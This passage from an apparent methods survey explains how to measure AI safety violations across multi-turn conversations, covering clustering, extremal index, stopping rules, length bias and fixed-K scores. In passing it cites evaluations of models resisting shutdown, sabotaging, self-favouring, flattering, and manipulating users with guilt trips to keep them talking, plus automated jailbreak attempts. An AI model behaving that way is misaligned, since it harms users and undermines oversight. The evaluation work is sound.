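The same researchers forecast aggregate risk, their term for the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once. This is the any-violation rule applied to a set of queries. They found that this risk can be high even when no single query is likely to produce the behaviour.

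One of their applications shows how the number of attempts can outweigh the quality of each. They compared two models as writers of attack queries and assumed that the better writer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cost at least ten times as much per query as Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, Sonnet's most dangerous query was worse than Haiku's when both wrote the same number, but Haiku's was worse when it wrote ten times as many queries for the same money. Similarly, a long conversation can get a worse worst-turn score than a short one because it has more turns, even if its turns are generally no worse.

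A forecast of this kind can also fail after safety training. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which trains models to make such forecasts more accurate, points out that lowering every risk score by the same factor doesn't change the shape of the tail, so the forecast may still be too low. Similarly, halving every turn's score halves the worst score at every length, so a long conversation's worst score is still the same multiple of a short one's.

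Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed answer because calculating it takes little compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the chance of any harmful reply to a query. They sample replies from an altered version of the model that complies more readily, then weight each reply by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

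They also sampled 10,000 replies from each of five models to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely reply, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 replies, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figure rose from the same 1.6% to 63.9%, so two models with equal scores on one reply differed by about ten points over 10,000. Because repeated replies to the same request are independent and the model stays the same, the rise comes from the number of attempts.

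Angell and colleagues predict the worst of n new queries directly from the formula for the maximum. If F(τ) is the share of test queries whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They estimated F from 30% of a set of 7,725 paraphrases of 309 harmful requests, and the predictions fitted the other 70% well. The random split probably put paraphrases of the same request in both groups, so this was an easier test than one with entirely new requests. The method also predicts zero chance of any risk higher than the highest in the test data, because F(τ) is 1 there, whereas the Gumbel method extends its line past that point.

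### From separate queries to turns

Both forecasting methods assume that queries are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. That is plausible for queries from many unconnected users. It could also hold for whole conversations, so a developer might use these methods to estimate how bad the worst of 100,000 separate conversations will be. The assumption fails for the turns of a single conversation, because each message depends on the ones before it. Angell and colleagues studied only single-turn queries, and they note that an extension to several turns would need a model of how users respond.

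The assumption of a fixed distribution is the easier one to relax. If turn i has its own distribution Fᵢ but the scores are still independent, F(x)ⁿ becomes F₁(x)F₂(x)…Fₙ(x). Using the average distribution for every turn slightly underestimates the worst score. For example, if five turns never reach the threshold and five others each reach it 20% of the time, 67% of conversations reach it, but applying the average rate of 10% to all ten turns gives 65%.

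Dependence between turns can matter much more, usually in the other direction, because an extra turn adds little new information when neighbouring turns have similar scores. Majumdar and colleagues show that if this similarity fades over a limited distance, a long series behaves roughly like a smaller number of independent blocks, and the distribution of its maximum can still approach one of the three families. If twenty turns with standard normal scores formed five independent blocks of four identical scores, the expected maximum would be 1.16, as for five independent turns, instead of 1.87. Statisticians measure this kind of reduction with the extremal index.

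## Violations that cluster within conversations

Violations can cluster within real conversations for two reasons, both of which break the assumption that turns are independent. One violation may make another more likely on the next turn, and some conversations may be riskier from start to finish because of their topic or user. In both cases, flags fall in fewer conversations, so the conversation rate is lower than the formula predicts from the same per-turn rate.

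### When one violation makes the next more likely

A simple model of carry-over is a two-state chain. Every turn is either clean or flagged, and its chance of a flag depends only on the turn before. The arise probability a is the chance of a flag after a clean turn, and the repeat probability r is the chance of a flag after a flagged one. Over a long series, moves from clean to flagged must be as common as moves back, so (1 − p)a = p(1 − r), where p is the per-turn rate. This gives

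p = a / (a + 1 − r).

To pass, a conversation has to start clean and stay clean for the other n − 1 turns. If the first turn has the usual chance p of a flag,

conversation rate = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹.

Suppose the judge flags 5% of all turns and 68% of turns that follow a flagged turn. To keep the overall rate at 5%, it must flag only about 1.7% of turns that follow an unflagged turn. A 20-turn conversation then has no flagged turns with probability 0.95 × 0.983¹⁹, or about 69%, so the judge flags about 31% of such conversations. If turns were independent and had the same 5% rate, it would flag 64%.

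| Turns | Independent turns | Repeat probability 38% | Repeat probability 68% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 16.8% | 11.2% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 49.4% | 31.2% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 81.3% | 58.7% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 96.8% |

When a flag on one turn makes a flag on the next more likely, the share of conversations with at least one flag grows more slowly with length. It still approaches 100%, because a new run of flags can start after any clean turn. If a flagged turn has a 68% chance of being followed by another, the share passes 50% after about 39 turns, compared with 14 if turns were independent.

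The best evidence that one failure can cause the next comes from an experiment with an arithmetic task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. On every turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even for very large models that were almost perfect when the planted history was correct. Because the researchers set the errors themselves, differences between conversations can't explain the result.

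Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Addition mistakes are also quite different from dangerous advice or flattery, so the experiment shows that carry-over is possible but not how strong it is for violations.

A violation can also make the next one less likely. In two-turn tests, *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that agents which had broken a rule often corrected themselves when asked to double-check, though GLM's violations tended to persist. For the same per-turn rate, this kind of correction makes the conversation rate slightly higher than it would be under independence. At a per-turn rate of 5%, the judge would flag 66% of 20-turn conversations if a flagged turn were never followed directly by another, compared with 64% if turns were independent.

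### The effective number of turns

The extremal index, written θ, summarises this kind of clustering as a number between 0 and 1. *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) credits the statistician Leadbetter with making the idea precise. In the definition, the threshold rises as the series gets longer, so that the expected number of flags stays close to a fixed value τ. With independent turns, the chance of no flag then approaches e^(−τ). If it approaches e^(−θτ) instead, θ is the extremal index.

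The n turns behave roughly like θn independent turns, so F(x)ⁿ becomes F(x)^(θn). When the extremal index θ is near 1, the highest scores cluster little, and when it is near 0, they cluster heavily. θ usually equals one divided by the average number of flags in a cluster, although Abadi, Freitas and Freitas (2018), in *Dynamical counterexamples regarding the Extremal Index*, constructed processes for which it doesn't.

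In the two-state chain, a run of flags lasts 1/(1 − r) turns on average. With a repeat probability r of 68%, that is about 3.1 turns, so the index θ is 0.32 and 20 turns count as 6.4 independent turns. This approximation gives a conversation rate of 28%, compared with the exact 31%. It is too low because θ describes long series with rare flags, while in a short conversation the first turn still counts in full. At 200 turns, the approximation gives 96.2% and the exact rate is 96.8%.

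An evaluator can estimate the index by dividing the number of clusters by the number of flags, as *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) describes. If the judge flags turns 4, 5, 6 and 15, there are two clusters and four flags, so the estimate is 0.5. The estimate depends on how many clean turns the evaluator requires to end a cluster.

Clustering affects worst scores in the same way. For exponential scores, replacing n with θn adds log θ to the expected maximum of a long conversation. If θ is 0.32, the expected worst score is about 1.1 units lower at every length, but it still grows just as fast with the number of turns.

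### When some conversations are riskier throughout

Suppose turns are independent within each conversation, but each conversation has its own per-turn rate p. This rate may be near zero for a user who asks for recipes and much higher for a user in a crisis. The conversation rate is then 1 minus the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all conversations.

A common choice for the spread of these rates is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). It gives an exact answer:

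share with no flag = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + n − 1)/(α + β + n − 1).

With α = 0.2 and β = 9.8, the mean per-turn rate is 2%. About 43% of conversations have a rate below 0.1%, while about 5% have one above 10%. The judge flags about 31% of 50-turn conversations. If every conversation had a rate of 2%, it would flag 64%.

The hazard at turn t is α/(α + β + t − 1). It falls from 2% at turn 1 to 1% at turn 11 and 0.33% at turn 51. This decline occurs only because the riskier conversations get flagged early and leave the unflagged group.

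The next table compares this mixture with a chain that has the same per-turn rate and a repeat probability of 65%.

| Turns | Independent turns, all at 2% | Two-state chain | Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 4.8% | 8.2% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 14.5% | 20.4% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| 200 | 98.2% | 76.5% | 46.2% |

The chain and the mixture have almost the same conversation rate at 50 turns, but their rates are 30 percentage points apart at 200 turns, because nearly half of the conversations in the mixture have so little risk that even 200 turns rarely produce a flag. An evaluator with data at only one length therefore can't safely predict the conversation rate at another. No single extremal index fits the mixture, because 50 turns count as about 18 independent ones, while 200 turns count as only about 31.

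A mixture also accounts well for the slow growth in Liao and colleagues' tests of AI companions. A beta distribution that matches their rates at one and three turns (α = 0.19, β = 1.75) predicts 25.3% at five turns and 29.1% at seven, close to the actual 25.1% and 28.1%. Differences between settings are enough to explain these numbers, though the fit doesn't rule out a real fall in risk during each dialogue.

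### Evidence from conversations

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, tested whether a violation at the start of a conversation predicts later ones. Their benchmark covers social behaviour such as flattery, claims of human feelings and attempts to keep the user talking. For this test, they started 270 conversations from 90 opening messages, each answered by three models. Another model, told nothing about violations, then played the user for three more turns.

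The researchers counted a conversation once for each requirement its opening message might lead a model to break, giving 1,125 cases. They then checked whether the model broke that same requirement again.

| Opening reply | Violations on each later turn | At least one in three later turns | Expected if turns were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 67.4% to 69.1% | 82.4% | 97% |
| Clean | 25.6% to 31.5% | 45.9% | at least 59% |

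Violations clustered in both groups. After a clean opening, the actual rate was 45.9%, well below the 59% that even the lowest of the later rates would have given if the turns had been independent. Huang and colleagues call 82.4% the repeat rate and 45.9% the arise rate, but these figures cover three turns together. The chain's repeat probability corresponds to the 69.1% at turn 2, and its arise probability corresponds to the 25.6%.

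A chain with those two values doesn't fit the later turns. If only the previous reply mattered, the gap between the groups would shrink from 43.5 points at turn 2 to about 8 points at turn 4, but the actual gap at turn 4 was 36 points. Some combinations of message, model and requirement may be riskier throughout. The opening reply may also influence every later turn because it stays in the conversation. Planting or removing violations in the history, as Sinha and colleagues did with errors, could separate the two explanations.

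With each of three different judges, a violation in the three later turns was 1.7 to 1.9 times as likely after a violating opening as after a clean one. The violation rates are much less general than this pattern, because the researchers had selected messages that tend to provoke violations, and a simulated user may react differently from a real one.

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, looked for clustering in real conversations. They built detectors for eight behaviours that may put users at psychological risk and applied them to 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations. A reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as average to show a behaviour if the previous reply had shown it. The ratio was lowest for claiming to have emotions and highest for encouraging the user's attachment. The researchers left out one behaviour, encouraging privacy violations, because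 it was too rare.

Ratios of this size can arise without any carry-over between turns. In the beta mixture above, turns within each conversation are independent, but a turn that follows a flag still has a 10.9% chance of being flagged, 5.5 times the 2% average, because conversations with a flag tend to be riskier. Comparing turns that are further apart would help distinguish a chain from a mixture, since the ratio fades with distance in a chain but stays the same in a mixture.

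The choice of data probably raised the ratios as well. The conversations come from *DelusionEval*, for which Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) chose passages showing particular harmful behaviours from the chat histories of 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm. Each behaviour was therefore likely to be concentrated in the passages chosen for it.

Users can also cause the clustering. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), an earlier analysis of chat histories from the same project, found that chatbots were 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within three messages of a user doing so. A user who keeps returning to the subject will produce a run of such replies even if the model's earlier replies have no effect on its later ones.

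False flags can cluster for similar reasons. When Akpinar and colleagues applied an AI judge to conversations with the companion app Replika, it flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming to have a physical body. About three-quarters of those replies contained role-play stage directions between asterisks. If the judge was wrong to take these literally, a user who likes role-play could cause false flags on many turns of the same conversation.

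Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, measured clustering in 202 conversations between people and four chatbots, with 11,639 pairs of user message and reply. An AI judge gave each pair three yes-or-no labels, one of them for manipulative behaviour by the chatbot. The median lag-1 autocorrelation (the correlation between the labels of neighbouring turns) was 0.35 for manipulation, and 0.31 and 0.16 for the other two labels. In the two-state chain, this correlation equals r − a. At a per-turn rate of 5%, a correlation of 0.35 implies a repeat probability of 38%, and 49% of 20-turn conversations would contain at least one violation.

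Conversations also differed in how often the chatbot was manipulative. These differences accounted for 40.3% of the variation in the manipulation label, whereas a correlation of 0.35 between neighbouring turns would produce only about 3.5% by itself. This suggests that manipulative turns were concentrated in some conversations and also tended to occur near each other within a conversation.

The sample is too narrow for a general figure. The conversations came from four German-speaking users, one of whom contributed 79.1% of the pairs. The judge also saw a summary of the whole conversation and its own labels for the five preceding turns, which may have made neighbouring labels more alike. Clustering also depends on the behaviour being labelled. In three public collections of dialogue between humans, labels for emotions, sentiment and questions had average autocorrelations near or below zero.

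### Why the independence formula corrects too much

The unadjusted conversation rate makes long conversations look worse than they are per turn. Solving the independence formula for the per-turn rate overcorrects for this when flags cluster within conversations. If a share R of n-turn conversations has a flag, the formula gives a per-turn rate of 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n). With clustered flags this estimate is too low, and the error usually grows with length, so long conversations look better than they are. In the beta mixture, the true mean rate is 2%, but the estimate is 1.7% from 5-turn conversations, 0.7% from 50-turn conversations and 0.3% from 200-turn conversations.

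Joy and Farhan's five-turn medical dialogues show the error in real data. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B both had a per-turn rate of about 35%, but solving the formula from their conversation rates gives about 18% for Llama and 26% for GPT-OSS. Both estimates are too low, and they create a false gap of eight percentage points between the models. Counting turn-level flags, when they are available, avoids the problem.

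### Resampling whole conversations

Clustering also makes estimates less certain, because a second flag in the same conversation adds less information than a flag in a new one. Suppose an evaluator has 200 conversations of 50 turns each, with per-turn rates that follow the beta distribution above. Treating all 10,000 turns as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 2.3% around an estimate of 2%. Clustering makes the variance of the estimate 1 + 49/11, or about 5.5, times as large, so the correct interval is about 1.4% to 2.6%.

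The evaluator can get such an interval without knowing how the flags cluster. The method is a bootstrap that draws whole conversations:

1. Draw 200 conversations at random from the 200 in the data, allowing repeats.
2. Keep every turn of each conversation drawn and calculate the per-turn rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing single turns instead of whole conversations would break up the clusters and make the interval too narrow. Drawing whole conversations also works for the conversation rate and the average worst score. It doesn't remove length bias, because every conversation drawn keeps its original length.

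Schessl measured the difference on recordings of counselling sessions that experts had labelled. For 24 correlations between the labels and simple text features, drawing whole recordings instead of single utterances widened the intervals by a median factor of 1.7 and a maximum of 4.0. The number of intervals that excluded zero fell from 22 to 17. In the chatbot data, a test that treated turns as independent found 65 significant associations, but only 35 of them remained significant when the analysis allowed for clustering.

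If the same people appear in many conversations, the conversations may not be independent either, and the evaluator should draw users first and then conversations. Moore and colleagues did this when they compared GPT-5.4 with and without a high reasoning setting. The rate of delusional behaviour was 2.6 percentage points lower with high reasoning, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 0.4, so the data don't establish that high reasoning helped.

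## What decides how long a conversation runs

A conversation can end when it reaches a turn limit or the end of its script, when the model commits a violation or refuses, or when the user leaves. The condition that ends it, called the stopping rule, affects the conversation rate and determines which conversations are long. Depending on the rule, flagged conversations from the same model can be longer than the others, shorter, or equally long.

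Suppose a model has a 10% chance of committing a violation on each turn, regardless of what came before, and a judge flags exactly the turns with violations. Suppose also that no conversation lasts more than eight turns.

| What ends the conversation | Conversation rate | Average turns, flagged | Average turns, unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 8 only | 57.0% | 8 | 8 |
| First violation, or turn 8 | 57.0% | 4.0 | 8 |
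| Refusal, or turn 8 | 31.4% | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| User leaves at random, or turn 8 | 33.1% | 5.5 | 3.5 |

The refusal row assumes that the model also refuses on 20% of turns. In the last row, the user has a 20% chance of leaving after each turn, whatever the model has said. Total violations divided by total turns is 10% in every row.

### Fixed scripts and turn limits

A fixed script gives every conversation the same number of turns, as in Joy and Farhan's five-turn dialogues, so length can't explain any difference within the test. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) built a benchmark this way for systems that monitor whole conversations. Its 600 harmful and 600 harmless conversations cover matching topics and all have eight user turns, so a classifier that uses only length can do no better than guess. The drawback is that scripted user messages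 can't respond to what the model says.

When a simulated user does respond, evaluators usually set a turn limit, which they choose partly to fit their budget. If nothing else ends a conversation early, the limit determines its length, as a fixed script would. Petri is an open-source tool in which one AI model, the auditor, plays the user and tests another. Its default limit is 30 turns, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, and Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* lists the limit as one of the two main settings that control cost. Bloom is a related tool that measures one chosen behaviour at a time. The version built on Petri has a default limit of 15 turns, and Meridian Labs' *Evaluation* includes example code for testing each model at both 15 and 30.

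If each turn independently had a 2% chance of containing a violation, the any-violation rule would flag 26% of conversations at 15 turns and 45% at 30. Petri and Bloom don't apply this rule directly, since their judge scores the whole transcript from 1 to 10. But if that score depends mainly on the worst moment, it will rise with the turn limit in a similar way.

Turn limits can also differ within one set of results. When Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues at Anthropic released *Bloom* (2025), they tested 16 models for four behaviours. They used one turn for a model's tendency to favour itself when judging, five for going along with a user's delusions and for resisting shutdown, and 15 for sabotage the model had been told to carry out. Every model had the same limit for a given behaviour, so the models are comparable in this respect. Comparing behaviours, such as whether models sabotage more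 often than they resist shutdown, would mix the effect of the behaviour with the effect of the number of turns.

A turn limit also causes censoring. A conversation that reaches a 15-turn limit without a flag might have had one on turn 16, so a clean result only means no flag within the limit.

### Stopping at the first violation

In the original version of Bloom, the model that plays the user ends the conversation once it has elicited the behaviour, or when the turns run out. Stopping early saves computing time and doesn't change the conversation rate, which is 57.0% in the table.

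Ending a conversation at its first violation changes results that depend on later turns. The conversation can contain at most one violation, its worst score can't rise any further, and we can't tell from the data whether the model would have repeated the violation or corrected itself.

Early stopping also reverses the relation between length and flags. In the table, flagged conversations last 4.0 turns on average and unflagged ones always last 8. Every conversation that ends before turn 8 has a flag, compared with 10% of those that reach turn 8. Someone who sorted these conversations by length might conclude that short ones are dangerous, although the hazard is 10% on every turn.

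Stopping a conversation early leaves the conversation rate unchanged only if the model that stops it and the judge that scores it agree on what counts as a violation. In Bloom, a separate judge scores the finished transcript, and a conversation counts towards the reported rate if it scores at least 7. Gupta and colleagues tested one model for self-favouring with a limit of 25 turns and report that the simulated user ended 45% of conversations prematurely. If the judge scores one of these conversations below 7, the missing turns might have produced a clearer case of self-favouring. A result labelled "25 turns" may therefore come largely from shorter conversations.

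Gupta and colleagues also found that self-favouring tended to become less common when they allowed more than one turn, because the model could take back a biased first answer. Under the any-violation rule, that first answer would still count, so extra turns could not lower the rate. The judge, which reads the whole transcript, therefore probably gives some credit for a correction.

*PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) shows how strongly this stopping rule can affect an analysis. The study generated 7,525 conversations in which one AI model tried to make another produce harmful content. An attempt counted as a success and ended when a judge's score passed a threshold. Otherwise, it ended as a failure after eight turns. The 69.6% of attempts that succeeded lasted 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attempt lasted eight.

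The researchers then trained classifiers to tell successes from failures, using numerical measures of how each conversation developed. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing the turn count from the inputs made almost no difference, because other inputs, such as the total distance a conversation had moved, also grew with the number of turns.

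When Ozmen and Majumdar cut all conversations to their first six turns, the AUROC fell to between 0.653 and 0.700. To estimate how much of the original result came from length, they assumed that the measures follow normal distributions and that the length-related ones are independent of the rest within each outcome. An AUROC then corresponds to a distance d between successes and failures, through

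AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

and the squared distances add up. An AUROC of 0.991 gives d = 3.35, and 0.700 gives d = 0.74. Length therefore accounts for (3.35² − 0.74²)/3.35², or about 95%, of the squared distance.

This figure is rough, partly because equalising the lengths also changed which conversations were compared. Of the 2,926 that remained, 21.9%, or about 640, were successes. That is about one in eight of the original 5,240 successes, whereas nearly all the failures stayed in. The second test therefore compared failures with unusually slow successes, which may be harder to tell from failures than typical successes are. Even so, Ozmen and Majumdar are right to recommend reporting results with and without equal lengths and treating a large gap between them as a warning.

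### Averaging the flagged share of each conversation

A natural way to correct for length is to average each conversation's share of flagged turns. This works if length is unrelated to the flags. If conversations stop at the first violation, averaging this way can more than double the apparent violation rate.

With a hazard of 10% and a limit of eight turns, a conversation that ends with a violation on turn t has one flagged turn out of t, so its share is 1/t. A conversation without a violation has a share of zero. The average share is

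0.1 × (1/1 + 0.9/2 + 0.9²/3 + … + 0.9⁷/8) ≈ 0.227,

or about 23%. Out of 1,000 conversations, 100 are expected to end with a violation on the first turn. Each has a flagged share of 100%, and together they account for 10 of the 23 percentage points, although they contain only 100 of about 5,695 turns.

Dividing all violations by all turns avoids the problem. The 1,000 conversations contain about 570 violations, and 570/5,695 is 10%. The limit doesn't affect this result, whereas the average share depends on it heavily:

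| Turn limit | Average of flagged shares | All violations ÷ all turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 10% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 10% |
| None | 25.6% | 10% |

The pooled rate has its own bias when some conversations are riskier than others. Suppose half of conversations have a hazard of 18% and half have a hazard of 2%, for an average of 10%. The riskier ones end sooner and contribute fewer turns, so with a limit of eight turns the pooled rate is 8.0%. That rate is correct for the turns that took place, but more of them came from the safer conversations. Survival estimates make this shift toward safer conversations easier to see because they track the hazard turn by turn.

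### Refusals and the choice to leave

If a refusal ends the conversation, a cautious model gets fewer turns in which to commit a violation. In the opening table, the model that refuses on 20% of turns has a conversation rate of 31.4%. A model that refuses on only 5% of turns, but also commits violations on 10%, would have a rate of 48.5%. Whether this difference is misleading depends on what users do after a refusal. If they give up, fewer of the cautious model's conversations do contain a violation. If they rephrase and try again, the test ends before those attempts and misses any violations they would produce.

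Flagged conversations average 6.1 turns under this rule, compared with 3.3 for clean ones, since many conversations are clean only because the model refused early.

A human or AI auditor can also decide when to stop. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains that a Petri audit runs until the auditor ends it or it reaches the turn limit. Flagged conversations will be shorter if the auditor stops once it finds a problem, while clean ones will be shorter if it gives up on a model that keeps resisting. Auditor models may differ in when they stop, so replacing the auditor can change how length relates to scores.

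When the tested model resists, Petri's auditor can also return the conversation to an earlier point and try a different message. The tested model's context no longer includes the abandoned branch, but the judge receives all the branches. The number of replies that could earn a bad score may therefore exceed the number of turns in any one branch.

In ordinary use, the user decides when a conversation ends. If users leave for reasons unrelated to the model's replies, flagged conversations tend to be longer than unflagged ones, as in the last row of the opening table. If bad replies drive users away, the link between length and flags weakens and may reverse.

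The same issue arises when the flag is an ordinary word. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) searched three collections of chatbot conversations for 60 farewell expressions, such as "goodbye" and "ttyl". It counted a conversation if any user message contained one, which is the any-violation rule applied to farewells. Between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations met this test, and the share rose with the number of messages, to over 50% among very long conversations. The researchers conclude that more engaged users are more likely to say goodbye, which may be true, but length alone would also raise the share. In one collection, the share levelled off, probably because a 15-minute limit on each session left few long conversations.

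### A baseline that uses only length

Evaluators can check for these problems by measuring how well turn count alone predicts the label. Mishra and colleagues propose this length-only baseline after finding an extreme case in published conversations based on CoSafe, a dataset of multi-turn attacks. All 750 conversations labelled as positive, in which a user gradually works towards a harmful request, have three turns, while the other 1,050 have one turn each. Turn count therefore separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0.

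Mishra and colleagues warn against reading the groups as "unsafe" and "safe", because many of the one-turn conversations are direct harmful requests. Their own risk score, which combines several measures of how a conversation changes, reached 0.9999 on the same data. GPT-4o-mini, the AI judge that read the transcripts, reached 0.659. Without the length-only baseline, the risk score would look far better than the judge.

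When the researchers replaced the one-turn conversations with 132 harmless chats that also had three user turns, the AUROC of their score fell to 0.083. The score ranked the harmless chats as riskier in most comparisons, apparently because they changed topic more. A trained version of the system still reached 0.99 on these data, but it could be using shortcuts other than length, since the harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections and may differ in style.

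To run the check, an evaluator uses each conversation's turn count as its score and calculates the AUROC. A value far from 0.5 is a warning that turn count alone predicts the flag. In the earlier example with a 10% hazard, a limit of eight turns and stopping at the first violation, the AUROC is 0.04. Giving shorter conversations higher scores instead raises it to 0.96. A classifier could therefore get close to Ozmen and Majumdar's 0.991 using only length, on data in which every turn carries the same risk.

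Real conversations can show a milder form of the problem. In a sample from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, Mishra and colleagues found that turn count alone separated 59 escalating conversations from 59 harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.68. Researchers can compare conversations of equal length in such data, but not in the CoSafe data, where no length occurs in both groups.

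### When the model's behaviour changes the length

A length-only baseline can show that length and flags are related, but not why. The model's behaviour may keep the user talking. De Freitas and colleagues tested this in experiments with 3,300 US adults, who tried to end a conversation with a chatbot. Manipulative replies, such as those that appealed to guilt or hinted at something the user would miss, increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did. In a separate test of popular companion apps, 37% of replies to a goodbye used such a tactic.

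Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* reports that conversations continued more than twice as long on average after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. The analysis controlled for each message's relative position in the conversation, but at any given relative position, such as halfway through, the number of messages left depends only on the total length. The result may therefore mean little more than that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. The researchers say such topics "could promote or result from" heavy use.

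If behaviour does lengthen conversations, adjusting for length removes part of its effect. Suppose two models both commit violations on 2% of turns, independently, but one persuades users to stay for 20 turns instead of 10. Its conversation rate is 33%, compared with 18% for the other model. Both models have the same per-turn rate and the same conversation rate over any fixed number of turns. These adjusted figures correctly describe how the models behave on each turn, but they don't show that a user who starts a conversation with the more persuasive model is more likely to encounter a violation because that model keeps the user talking longer.

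Dividing violations by the number of turns can reward the behaviour an evaluator wants to detect. If a chatbot answers a goodbye on turn 10 with a guilt trip and the user leaves anyway, one turn in ten is a violation. If the guilt trip works and the user stays for ten more turns, all harmless, the rate falls to one in twenty.

Comparing only conversations of the same length doesn't solve this problem. The more persuasive model's 20-turn conversations include ordinary users it persuaded to stay, while the other model's come mostly from users who wanted a long conversation from the start. If users who want long conversations tend to raise riskier subjects, the less persuasive model will look worse for a reason unrelated to its behaviour.

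An evaluator can avoid this selection by setting the number of turns in advance and measuring violations over those turns. The evaluator can measure how long each model keeps users talking in a separate experiment where users are free to leave.

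## Worst-turn scores adjusted for length

An evaluator can still adjust worst-turn scores after collecting conversations of different lengths. Some adjustments give every conversation the same number of chances to produce a flag, and others raise the score needed to flag longer conversations.

### The fixed-K score

Phang and colleagues, who warned that the any-violation rule makes false positives more likely in long conversations, propose a correction in their appendix. The corrected score is the probability that at least one of K turns drawn at random from a conversation has a flag.

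Suppose the judge flagged m of the conversation's N turns, and write C(N, K) for the number of ways to choose K turns out of N. Since N − m turns have no flag, C(N − m, K) of these choices contain no flag. Every choice is equally likely, so

fixed-K score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K).

In a conversation of 40 turns with two flagged, a draw of K = 10 turns leaves out 30, so it misses the first flag with probability 30/40. If it does, 29 of the other 39 turns are also left out, so it misses the second flag with probability 29/39. The chance of missing both is the product, 56%, so the fixed-K score is 44%. The any-violation rule would give this conversation 100%.

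A conversation of N turns with one flag scores K/N, which is 25% when K is 10 and N is 40. A conversation without flags scores zero. If a conversation has fewer than K turns, Phang and colleagues keep the ordinary yes-or-no result.

### Why the number of turns drops out

Suppose flags are independent, each turn has the same chance p of a flag, and the flags have no effect on the number of turns. Any particular set of K turns is then free of flags with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The ratio C(N − m, K)/C(N, K) is the share of all such sets that are free of flags. Since every set has the same chance of being free of flags, the expected share is also (1 − p)ᴷ. So

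expected fixed-K score = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

for every N of at least K. With a per-turn rate of 2% and K at 10, the expected score is 18.3% whether conversations have 10, 40 or 200 turns. The conversation rate would rise from 18.3% to 55.4% and then 98.2%.

This result holds for averages over many conversations. Among individual conversations with the same share of flagged turns, longer ones score lower. One flag in 10 turns gives 100%, four in 40 give 70% and 20 in 200 give 66%. The averages are equal because many short conversations have no flags and score zero.

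Ecologists face a similar problem, because a larger sample of animals usually contains more species. They correct for it with rarefaction, which calculates how many species a smaller random sample would contain on average. A species with m of the N animals appears in a sample of K with probability 1 − C(N − m, K)/C(N, K), and the sum of these probabilities over all species is the expected number of species. The fixed-K score is this probability for a single species, with turns in place of animals and flagged turns in place of that species' members.

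Programmers know the formula as pass@k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) uses it to estimate the chance that at least one of k programs written by a model passes its tests. The paper's proof assumes that the number of correct programs is binomial and reaches the same result. The paper also warns against putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which underestimates the chance on average. For the 40-turn conversation, where the observed rate is 5%, this gives 40% instead of 44%.

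### The highest of K turns

The same idea works for scores. Sort the N scores from lowest to highest as x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ x_N. The score xᵢ is the highest in a draw of K turns if the draw includes it and takes the other K − 1 turns from the i − 1 below it. There are C(i − 1, K − 1) ways to do this, so

expected maximum of K turns = [C(K − 1, K − 1)x_K + … + C(N − 1, K − 1)x_N] / C(N, K).

*ProofOptimizer* (2025), a paper on training models to simplify mathematical proofs, derives this formula and shows that it is unbiased for independent scores. If lower scores are worse, negating the scores before the calculation and the result afterward gives the expected minimum.

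The invented conversation about a cold had scores of 1, 0, 2, 7, 1 and 3. If K is 3, there are 20 possible draws. Ten have a maximum of 7, six have a maximum of 3, three have a maximum of 2 and one has a maximum of 1. The expected maximum is 95/20, or 4.75, compared with 7 for the whole conversation.

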